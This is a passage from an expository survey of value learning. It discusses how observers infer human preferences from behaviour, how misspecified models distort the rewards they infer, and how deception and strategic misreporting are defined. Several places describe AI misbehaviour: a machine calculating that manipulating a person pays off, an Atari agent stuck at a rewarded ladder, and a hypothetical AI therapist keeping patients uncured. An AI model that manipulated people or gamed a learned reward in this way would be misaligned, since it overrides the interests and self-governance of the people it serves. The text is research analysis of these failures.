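Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which both explanations are realistic. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The cards on the table are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, and Alice holds two more kings. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold and let Bob have the money, or she can call, and the better hand wins it.

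She may want the money. She may also be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her choice depends on her motive and her belief:

| | She thinks she has the better hand | She thinks Bob has the tens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | call | fold |
| She wants Bob to win | fold | call |

If Alice calls, the observer can conclude that she either wants the money and is relying on the odds, or wants Bob and is relying on his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, so a helper who guessed wrong would work directly against her.

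Alice is rational under both explanations, and the example shows a milder ambiguity than the theorem does. An observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually reveal her motive, but they note that drawing such inferences about people already relies on many assumptions. For instance, the observer assumes that she understands the cards and that her motive hasn't changed since the last hand.

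He might also look at how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see that the first is meant to win and the second to lose, as long as the quantity labelled as the chance of winning is labelled correctly. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would first have to work out what its internal states represent.

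### Evidence beyond behaviour

The theorem also applies to what people say about themselves, because speaking is behaviour. If a man says that he would be exercising instead of watching television if he were more rational, his statement seems to rule out all three degenerate explanations. But the greedy pair still fits if its reward function assigns 1 to saying that sentence. To treat the statement as evidence about his goals, the observer must assume that people generally know what they want and report it honestly. This is often true, but people also misjudge themselves and sometimes have reasons to mislead.

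In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help separate preferences from irrationality. Byrnes guessed that it would not without a further function that turned the model into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases. One might try to derive this function from evolution, by treating apparent biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult to work out, and that human goals are certainly not the same as what evolution selects for.

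The theorem does not cover evidence about what happens inside a brain, so such evidence might help separate preferences from irrationality. If neuroscientists found one brain system that evaluates outcomes and another that plans, they would have good grounds for calling only the first a source of goals. They would still need to explain why that system's evaluations matter more than, for example, the person's considered opinions.

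Background knowledge also helps to distinguish preferences from mistakes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies has reason to conclude that he made a mistake. But if it learned of his dislike from his behaviour, it had to interpret that behaviour too, using some assumption about how he chooses.

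### Why people agree about mistakes

People sometimes disagree about each other's preferences, but in ordinary cases they mostly agree. For example, almost everyone who sees a man push a door marked "pull" draws the same conclusion about what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this agreement is consistent with the theorem. They say the theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

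Many normative assumptions are so familiar that we hardly notice them. One is that people come closer to achieving their goals than to achieving the opposite, which excludes the anti-greedy planner and the reversed Ana. Another is that someone who pays more for chocolate because it tastes better is expressing a preference, while someone who pays more because of her social security number is making a mistake. The behaviour has the same form in both cases, since some feature of the situation changes the price she will pay.

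A machine needs such an assumption to recognise manipulation. Suppose it can leave a person alone or manipulate her into pursuing a new goal. If she then pursues the new goal, the observer can say either that she now really wants it or that the machine has overridden what she wants. Her behaviour fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may manipulate her even if it thinks the first account unlikely, because it can choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy. For instance, let her life be worth 10 if the machine leaves her alone. If it manipulates her, the result is worth 100 if she really acquires the new goal and 8 by her old wishes. A machine that gives the first account a probability of only 5 per cent would calculate

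$$0.05 \times 100 + 0.95 \times 8 = 12.6,$$

and manipulate her. If she is less than fully rational, it can also gain by making her pursue her existing goals more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet capture a person's interest in governing herself.

How many normative assumptions a machine needs is an open question. Armstrong's *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* suggests that only a few are probably necessary, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. Once the basic assumptions were right, a machine might learn much from the large amount of data people produce about themselves. But people write for other people, so they rarely state the assumptions they share.

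### Learning biases from data

Researchers can learn about biases from behaviour if they make additional assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. They specified the possible biases in advance, which excluded the degenerate planners from their model.

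Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated whether a program could do without such a list. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work, probably in an earlier version, a promising first attempt. The method started with a planner that had many adjustable parameters and behaved like a Boltzmann-rational person, then changed the parameters to fit a systematically irrational person. It assumed that the person's planner is close to Boltzmann rationality and that the program could learn the planner from examples, much as someone who knew that Ana wanted to get home quickly on ten evenings could use her mistakes on those evenings to interpret her behaviour on the eleventh.

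Both assumptions are normative, but they are far weaker than assuming a complete planner, and an observer can sometimes check them. If Ana's mistakes on the first five evenings don't predict those on the next five, her planner is probably less stable than the observer thought. The second assumption seems more trustworthy than the first, because an observer often knows what someone is trying to do, such as when they ask for directions to the station.

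A biased person's behaviour can reveal preferences that a rational person's would hide, provided the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example with two rewards of different sizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer cannot tell from her route which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can infer her preference.

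### Is this Hume's problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is never entail a statement about what ought to be. In their comparison, a person's behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the person's reward function to the "ought".

The comparison is only partly right. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts about how a person would judge an outcome if she encountered it. On that view, an observer who infers preferences from behaviour is inferring one kind of fact from another, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from its symptoms. The doctor also needs background assumptions, but further evidence can test them.

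Hume's point applies when the psychological facts are known and a helper still has to decide what to do about them. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a man smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly believes smoking is harmless. Knowing more about his mind would not answer that question. Hume's point also applies if brains don't divide neatly into goals and planning, because someone must then decide which of a person's tendencies to serve and which to correct.

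*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of behavioural data can settle why a person picked one option over another. The choice may come from a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding. But these are different psychological states, and they often lead to different behaviour later. Someone who misunderstood the options, for example, will usually change her choice after an explanation. Spizzirri is more convincing when he argues that assuming a utility function only moves Hume's is-ought gap, since the assumption is itself a normative commitment.

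### A biased user in a different world

Even the narrower question of whether a person has one particular bias can be impossible to answer by watching her, as Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their setting, a user chooses repeatedly between options that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities she doesn't know. Before each choice, she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate, a method called Thompson sampling. She updates her beliefs correctly, but from distorted memories. The observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

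Suppose the user remembers every success correctly but remembers half of her failures as successes. Two options succeed 40 and 60 per cent of the time. To her, they seem to succeed at rates of

$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.8.$$

She therefore acts exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed 70 and 80 per cent of the time. More generally, if she remembers a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$, an option with success rate $\mu$ seems to her to succeed with probability $u\mu + v(1-\mu)$.

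The proof takes the choices in order. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. What they then remember also has the same probabilities, so their beliefs stay matched, and so do all their later choices. An observer who starts out thinking the user is as likely to be biased as not will still think so after a million choices. In simulations, several statistical classifiers identified the biased user about 50 per cent of the time, as often as guessing would, and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did no better from the same records.

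In this example the bias is fairly harmless, because the better option still seems better. But suppose the user remembers 30 per cent of her successes and 80 per cent of her failures as successes. The worse option then seems to succeed 60 per cent of the time and the better one 50 per cent, so she comes to favour the worse one. Her choices still match those of an unbiased user in another world, so a machine that learned from them would recommend the wrong option.

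Biechy and colleagues' result depends on the observer not knowing the outcomes. In their simulations, an observer who also saw the rewards could learn which user was which. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment completely but still can't identify the reward function, because the observer allows for every possible planner.

### Testing the user with failures

Some biases depend on what a person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, the user always notices successes, but the more confident she is in an option, the less likely she is to notice its failures. In one version, she notices at most a quarter of an option's failures if she expects it to succeed half the time, and at most one in a hundred if she expects it to succeed 90 per cent of the time. Each unnoticed failure makes her more confident. Biechy and colleagues prove that she may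 stay with a worse option forever if she wasn't too hopeful about the alternatives at the start. In a simulation with 4,000 such users, 1,824 got stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80 per cent of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the biased users had about 17 times the regret of unbiased ones.

An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly. Suppose biased and unbiased users both expect the option to succeed about 83 per cent of the time. After 16 forced failures in a row, the unbiased user's estimate falls to about 23 per cent, so she usually chooses something else. A biased user who has mistaken every failure for a success now expects the option to succeed about 95 per cent of the time, so she keeps choosing it.

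Biechy and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. In the first, the observer also forces the user to keep choosing the option. This identified users with 95 per cent accuracy after about 16 rounds, compared with the 260 required by the general guarantee. In the second, the observer makes the option fail only when the user picks it herself. This took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced fewer than 10 forced failures on average, because she soon stopped choosing the option.

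These figures are for an extreme bias, in which a user with the starting beliefs above would notice fewer than one failure in 3,000. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that she initially noticed about one in nine, the gentler method failed to reach the same accuracy within 600 rounds. Forcing her choices still reached it in about 24 rounds.

The test can fail completely if the bias doesn't depend on beliefs. Someone who forgets half of her successes but always remembers failures will record a forced failure exactly as an unbiased user would, so the two remain indistinguishable. But forced failures do distinguish the user who remembers half of her failures as successes from her unbiased counterpart, because she will remember about half of the forced failures as successes too, while the counterpart will remember none that way. Biechy and colleagues do not calculate how many forced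 failures an observer would need.

### What the test costs and leaves open

Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate most people, and Biechy and colleagues expect many would lose trust in the system or give up on it. They say systems should never fabricate outcomes in real use, and they recommend studies in which people consent, little is at stake and the counter-evidence is genuine. Finding a bias also doesn't correct it or make the person better off.

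The impossibility proof covers only biases that don't depend on beliefs, so it leaves open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Data from many users in the same environment might reveal the true success rates, and an observer could then test only the few people whose choices remained ambiguous. But if the users' environments can vary without restriction, a population of biased people can look like an unbiased population in different environments.

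No people took part in these experiments. When Qwen3-4B played the user, it reported up to 35 per cent of failures as successes if it had strong expectations. This resembles the assumed bias but doesn't show that people behave this way. When the model observed forced failures, it gave biased users higher suspicion scores than unbiased ones in up to 92 per cent of pairs, but its yes-or-no verdicts were right at most 68 per cent of the time.

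The guarantees also hold only if the user is one of the two kinds the observer considers. A person who keeps choosing an option through 16 failures may have confirmation bias, but she may also be acting from habit, like Ana with the indifferent planner, or have noticed that someone is staging the failures.

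## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward

An observer who cannot learn a person's planner from her behaviour has to assume one, and his assumption will be at least partly wrong. This error distorts the reward function he infers.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 4 now and does her damage worth 10 later. She weighs later harm at only 0.3 of its full value, so the cigarette seems to her to be worth 4 − 0.3 × 10 = 1, and she smokes. An observer knows how much she enjoys smoking but assumes that she gives the future its full weight. He concludes that the damage matters less than 4 to her. A machine that relied on his conclusion would supply her with cigarettes, and each one would leave her 6 worse off by her own values, with the later damage counted in full.

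More data would make the observer more certain of the same wrong estimate. If she is Boltzmann-rational apart from this bias, with $\beta = 1$, she smokes 73 per cent of the time when she has the chance. The observer infers that a cigarette is worth 1 to her, and so puts the damage at 3. Another smoker, who has no bias and really does suffer damage of 3, would smoke just as often, and the machine would be right to supply her. Calling the first smoker's discounting a bias is a normative assumption, though anyone who smokes and wishes she didn't would probably accept it.

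### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in a behavioural model leave the inference sound. Let $f$ be the observer's model and $g$ the person's planner. If her true reward function is $R^*$, he sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers some reward function $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if four conditions hold:

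- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that his model rules out.
- If $f$ were correct, the observer would always infer a reward function equivalent to the true one.
- $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise there is no error to be robust to.

"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same best policies. The smoker example violates the first condition under both meanings, because with damage of 10 she behaves like an unbiased person with damage of 3, but only the unbiased person is better off smoking.

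Skalse and Abate prove that a model which meets the third condition tolerates an error only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with equivalent preferences. For the standard models, this gives:

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | a wrong $\beta$ | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
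| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong $\alpha$ | no simple description |
| Optimal | none | none |

A wrong $\beta$ is harmless because it only rescales the rewards, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The optimal model is not robust to any misspecification, because under this model any change in the set of best actions implies different preferences.

Boltzmann rationality tolerates a much wider range of behaviour when the observer only needs the best policies. The person's lapses can then follow any pattern, as long as the best action is the most common one in every situation. This covers many kinds of carelessness, but not a bias like the smoker's, which is strong enough to make the wrong action the most common one.

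### A wrong discount factor or timetable

The smoker's observer was wrong about how much weight she gives the future. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. None of them is robust to a wrong transition function either. However small the error, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Standard models also assume that people discount at a constant rate, but much behavioural research suggests that they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

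These are worst cases, and a mistake about the environment can be fairly harmless. Suppose an observer knows Ana's $\beta$ and her rewards for walking and for the bus ride, but not her reward for waiting. If he thinks the chance of a bus in the next five minutes is 60 per cent when it is really 50, he infers a reward of −1.08 for waiting instead of −1.

Problems arise when he allows the reward to depend on whether the bus comes, because enormous rewards for the two outcomes can then offset each other at the chance he assumes. A machine that used these rewards with the same wrong timetable would still tell Ana to wait, because the two errors would cancel out. If someone corrected the assumed chance of the bus coming by one percentage point, the machine might tell her to walk home.

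Skalse and Abate argue that the observer must restrict the rewards his method can infer to avoid such results. Assumptions about the person's true rewards are not enough alone, because every reward function has misleading alternatives that fit the same behaviour. If the inferred rewards can depend only on the state and the action, for instance, the method can't infer separate rewards for the two results of waiting. The restriction helps only if the person's true rewards meet it too, and even then some errors about the environment may still be harmful.

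Small errors in the observed behaviour, which any finite sample contains, can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and another prefers coffee to tea by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, the first chooses tea 50.25 per cent of the time and the second 49.75 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible under any behavioural model in which policies change continuously with rewards.

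This proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the scale of the rewards, so it counts the reversal as the largest possible error, although the wrong drink would lower either person's reward by only 0.01. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't remove the problem, because potential shaping can make the numbers large without making the person care any more about her choice. In practice, the results about discount factors and transition functions are more worrying, since they also apply to people with strong preferences.

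### What the person does not know

An observer can also be wrong about what a person knows or can do. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes she knew the opening hours, he will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. A program that watches a forgetful person's keystrokes might conclude that she likes resetting her passwords. And if the observer thinks a person could have done something that was impossible for her, he may infer that she wanted to avoid it.

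People also plan with simplified mental representations, which save effort but can omit something important, as Mark Ho and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) calls such a representation a *construal* and examines what happens when an observer ignores it. For example, the observer might think that a pedestrian standing in a bike lane wants a bicycle to hit her, when she just hasn't noticed the lane.

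Their experiment used three mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. Blocks stood in the way, but some had notches, lighter squares that a walker could pass through. A simulated walker who preferred pink but didn't notice the notches saw a route to the pink goal in only one maze, so she went to yellow in the other two. A standard IRL program confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. Inferring her construal along with her rewards gave the correct answer, that she preferred pink.

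Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred and whether she had noticed the notches. In this hard case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier ones. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that modelled construals and at 0.76 with those of the standard one. These correlations rest on only four cases, and the instructions had warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The study shows that most people can allow for someone else's ignorance when they know what she might have missed. A machine in an ordinary street would first have to work out which of countless features a person might be ignoring.

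Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much value a machine can lose by ignoring construals. If $T$ is the real transition function and $\tilde T$ the one in the person's head, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\,\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1,$$

where $|R|_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty and the last factor measures how far the two transition functions differ. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fraction is 90 times the largest reward; with 0.99, it is 9,900 times. The limit does shrink to zero as the person's picture becomes accurate. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's results, because the limit applies only to the policies that the method fits to the demonstrations, while they compare how the inferred and true rewards rank every policy.

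### Procrastination and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. Finishing earlier would have been slightly better, so a rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. The smoker's habit of giving everything later a weight of 0.3 would explain the delay. If finishing the paper is worth 5 to her and doing the work is worth −1, working today seems to be worth 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2. She therefore puts it off every day, expecting to work the next, until the last day, when she can't delay any longer.

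In the simulation, an observer who assumed she was rational apart from random lapses was almost certain after six idle days that she didn't care about the paper. When she finally wrote it, he attributed the whole episode to randomness, and after nine days of observation he was roughly back at his initial estimate. An observer whose model allowed for steep discounting of the near future never became confident that she didn't care.

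When people follow long-term plans, a model can also predict their behaviour well and still be completely wrong about its purpose. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which she simply enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her real goal but gets a few details wrong may do worse, in which case selecting models for predictive accuracy would favour the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals, such as what she does on day 100.

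The necessary data may also be missing. A company may have a record of what a student read online but not of the exam she was preparing for. Many data sets contain brief records of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

### Mistaking means for ends

The person who works for 99 days values the work only for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly a machine can go wrong if it treats such a means as an end. Its first example is a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes the taste and wants to be healthy.

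In Markov decision process terms, the mistake is to confuse a state's *reward* with its *value*, which also includes the later rewards the person expects. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states. The machine spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach a preparatory state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then the goal, which gives a large reward and returns the machine to the ordinary state.

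Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and the machine needs 50 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. A full round takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step. Suppose also that the observer notices that the person is pleased whenever the machine reaches the preparatory state, and so assigns that state a reward of 1 instead of its true reward of −1. With this reward, a full round earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 1 per step. The machine therefore stays in the preparatory state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

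Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion can have this effect. If the inferred reward includes some value, however small the share, the machine gets stuck whenever the goal is rewarding enough and takes long enough to reach again. With the numbers above, a mixture containing 8 per cent value is enough.

Potential shaping has no such effect, because any reward it adds for reaching a state is offset at the next step. An observer who mistakes value for reward adds expected future reward at every step and never subtracts it.

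The standard way of learning from comparisons can lead to this mistake because it assumes that a person who compares two clips of a game adds up the rewards in each. She may also consider how well placed the player is at the end, and so prefer a clip that ends near the treasure even if neither clip reaches it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way and compare single moves from the same position, and if the comparisons link all the states, then the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

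Something similar happened when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave the agent credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and a machine can stay in promising but unrewarding ones. In their hypothetical example, an AI therapist learns from therapists' transcripts to praise short periods without compulsive hand-washing. Because a cured patient would stop coming, the system might keep encouraging these short periods forever. Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of reward and value.

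Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. The method assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and it learns both from their choices. Comparisons between clips that end in the same state should be especially useful, because the value of that state cancels out, leaving only the rewards.

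### How far more realistic models help

A better model can lead to the right decision without being exactly right. If the smoker's observer assumes that she gives later costs a weight of $w$, he infers damage of $3/w$. With a weight of 0.5 he puts the damage at 6, which is still too low but high enough that he stops supplying cigarettes. Any weight below 0.75 leads to the same decision. In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate cite, wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, and the errors shrank as the models improved.

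But a model that is realistic about most people can be wrong about a particular person. If the observer applies the weight of 0.3 to the smoker who has no bias, he infers damage of 10 instead of 3 and denies her cigarettes that she is right to want. He may also misjudge someone who is acting for an audience, such as a person who exaggerates a movement to teach it. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will be free of such errors. They recommend checking learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of data, and using methods that allow for mistakes in the rewards.

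The observer could instead infer the weight together with the damage, but the smoker's choices show only that the two multiply to 3, so he has to rely on his prior beliefs. If he thinks weights of 0.3 and 1 are equally likely, the expected damage is (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5, and supplying a cigarette would leave her 2.5 worse off on average. He should therefore withhold the cigarette and look for evidence beyond her smoking, such as whether she has ever tried to quit.

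## What separates deliberate misrepresentation from miscommunication

The observer drew the wrong conclusion about the smoker, who was not trying to communicate anything. But people often do try to convey or hide what they want, and then they may cause the false inference themselves. The *sender* has a preference and produces a *signal*, which may be a choice, a demonstration, a ranking or a label. The *receiver* decodes the signal by some rule.

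### Three ways to report 9 degrees

Three flatmates want their flat at 18, 22 and 23 degrees. Each enters a temperature on her own dial, and the thermostat heats the flat to the average of the three entries. Truthful entries give 21 degrees, which is too warm for Cleo, the first flatmate. The other two entries add up to 45, so she can get exactly what she wants by entering 3 × 18 − 45 = 9:

$$\frac{9+22+23}{3}=18.$$

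The log shows that Cleo entered 9. She may want 9 degrees. She may want 18 and have entered 9 to pull the average down. That would be a *deliberate misrepresentation*, a signal she chose because it differs from her preference and because she expects it to serve her better than an accurate one. Or she may want 18 and have misread the dial. That would be a *miscommunication*, a false inference about her preference that she did not intend and would want corrected.

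The size of the error doesn't distinguish these two failures, since it is nine degrees in both. A deliberate misrepresentation can even be accurate. If Cleo meant to enter 9 but misread the dial and entered 18, she would have told the truth by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a similar case from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

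Most people seem to judge whether a statement is a lie by what the speaker believed. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes an experiment in which Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether she meant to deceive. The four stories that readers most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed her statement was false.

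### Intending a false belief

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many require intention because it excludes accidents. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. She has misled him without deceiving him, which makes this a clear case of miscommunication.

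People can deceive with true statements. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she went out with him the night before. People can also deceive through actions, as when someone trying to catch a thief packs a bag as if for a holiday. Choices and demonstrations can therefore be deliberately misleading.

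Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have turned this idea into a formal definition, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise. It refers only to what agents do and would do:

- An agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.
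- An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the outcome were certain anyway, the agent would not mind following the other policy.
- A sender *deceives* a receiver about a claim if she intends to cause his decision, he falsely believes the claim, and she does not believe it.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend its position or retreat. An enemy sees what the army does and wants to attack only if the army is weak. The army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak army earns 1 if it retreats, because the enemy attacks, and 2 if it defends, because the enemy holds off. If the enemy were certain to hold off, the weak army would retreat and earn 3, so its reason for defending is to prevent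 the attack. The enemy acts as it would against a strong army, and the weak army knows that it isn't one, so all three conditions for deception hold.

Whether Cleo deceives anyone depends on who or what receives her entry. Suppose a landlord sets the heating by hand and trusts the flatmates. If he knew that Cleo wanted 18, he would choose 21. Instead he chooses 18. She has deceived him, because he acts as though she wanted 9 and she would have told the truth if he had been certain to choose 18 anyway. A thermostat that always averages has no beliefs, so she cannot deceive it. It also isn't an agent in Sahbane and colleagues' sense, since an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

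To apply the test to Cleo, the receiver would have to know that she wants 18, which is what he is trying to find out. He therefore can't use this definition of deception to detect it.

### Seeking a better outcome

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions, is concerned with whether someone can get a better outcome by reporting something other than her true preferences, not with beliefs. Rules under which no one can gain this way, whatever the others report, are called *strategy-proof*, and averaging is not one of them.

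Bailey and Tovey (2021), in *Conditions for Stability in Strategic Matching*, study algorithms that use people's ranked lists to find *stable* matchings between two groups. A matching is stable if no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners and nobody would rather be alone. No algorithm that always produces a matching stable for the submitted lists is strategy-proof, so people can sometimes get a better partner by submitting a false list.

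Suppose the firms North and South each have one job. North prefers Dana and South prefers Eli, but Dana prefers South and Eli prefers North. In the standard Gale–Shapley algorithm, with the firms making the offers, North offers its job to Dana and South offers its job to Eli. Each applicant has only one offer and accepts it, so both get their second choice. If Dana falsely claims that she would rather have no job than work for North, the algorithm turns North down on her behalf. North then offers its job to Eli, who drops South, and South offers its job to Dana. Both applicants end up with their first choice.

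Dana's lie doesn't have to fool anyone. In Bailey and Tovey's model, everyone knows everyone else's true preferences, and people submit false lists only to change what the algorithm does.

The theory on its own allows absurd lies, such as everyone claiming to prefer being alone, since no single person could gain by changing her list. Bailey and Tovey therefore assume that people are *minimally dishonest*, meaning that they lie only as far as it benefits them. They measure the size of a lie by the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Dana's true order is South, North, no job, and she swaps only the last two, so her lie has size 1. In the experiments Bailey and Tovey cite, people rarely lied without a benefit and were more reluctant to tell bigger lies. Some also refused to lie when someone else would lose much more than they would gain.

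Under this assumption, Bailey and Tovey prove that, with most of the usual algorithms, every equilibrium in which people don't randomise gives a matching that is stable by their true preferences. False lists can therefore still lead to a good decision, but someone who used Dana's list to learn about her would wrongly conclude that she can't stand North.

### When everyone expects exaggeration

The two definitions agree on simple cases but disagree on others:

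| What Cleo does | Does she intend a false belief? | Does she misreport to get a better outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the dial and enters 9 | no | no |
| Enters 9 to influence a landlord who trusts her | yes | yes |
| Enters 9 into a thermostat that only averages | no | yes |
| Tells the landlord, truthfully, that she once slept well at 9 degrees, so that he will think she wants 9 | yes | only if a report includes what she implies |

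The definition based on outcomes is more useful here because a system that learns from reports needs to determine whether it can take them at face value. The definition should cover a signal's implied meaning as well as its literal meaning, or it would exclude the last case.

The definitions also conflict when the receiver expects exaggeration. If he knows what Cleo is doing and can see the other two entries, he can calculate from her 9 that she wants (9 + 45)/3 = 18. Her report is strategic, but it deceives no one. Sobel gives the examples of sellers who overpraise their products and referees who overrate job candidates. Their statements are lies, but they don't deceive readers who fully discount the praise.

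Even so, such exaggeration can destroy information. Suppose all three flatmates know each other's wishes and play the same game on dials that run from 5 to 35. If they enter 5, 26 and 35, the heating goes to 22 and none of them can do better by changing her own entry. The second flatmate has what she wants, Cleo cannot go lower and the third cannot go higher. An outsider who understood the game could infer that the second flatmate wants 22, Cleo wants no more than that and the third wants no less, but he could not recover Cleo's 18 or the third flatmate's 23. A rule that picked the middle report would have reached the same 22 with everyone telling the truth.

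People who expect lies can still be deceived. Suppose half of all job applicants are strong. All the strong ones say they are strong, and so do half of the weak ones. An employer who knows this and hears the claim correctly puts the chance that it is true at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. But when a weak applicant makes the claim, he ends up further from the truth than if she had admitted she was weak.

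Sobel's definition counts this as deception. Let $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ be the receiver's beliefs after message $m$. The message is deceptive when the truth is $\theta$ if some other message $n$, which would leave $\theta$ possible in his eyes, satisfies

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m) = p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n) + (1-p)\,\rho,$$

where $p$ is less than 1 and $\rho$ gives the truth no probability at all. In other words, $m$ dilutes the beliefs that $n$ would have produced with something completely false. The weak applicant's claim fits with $p = 1/3$: an admission would have made the employer certain that she was weak, and her claim leaves him only one-third sure.

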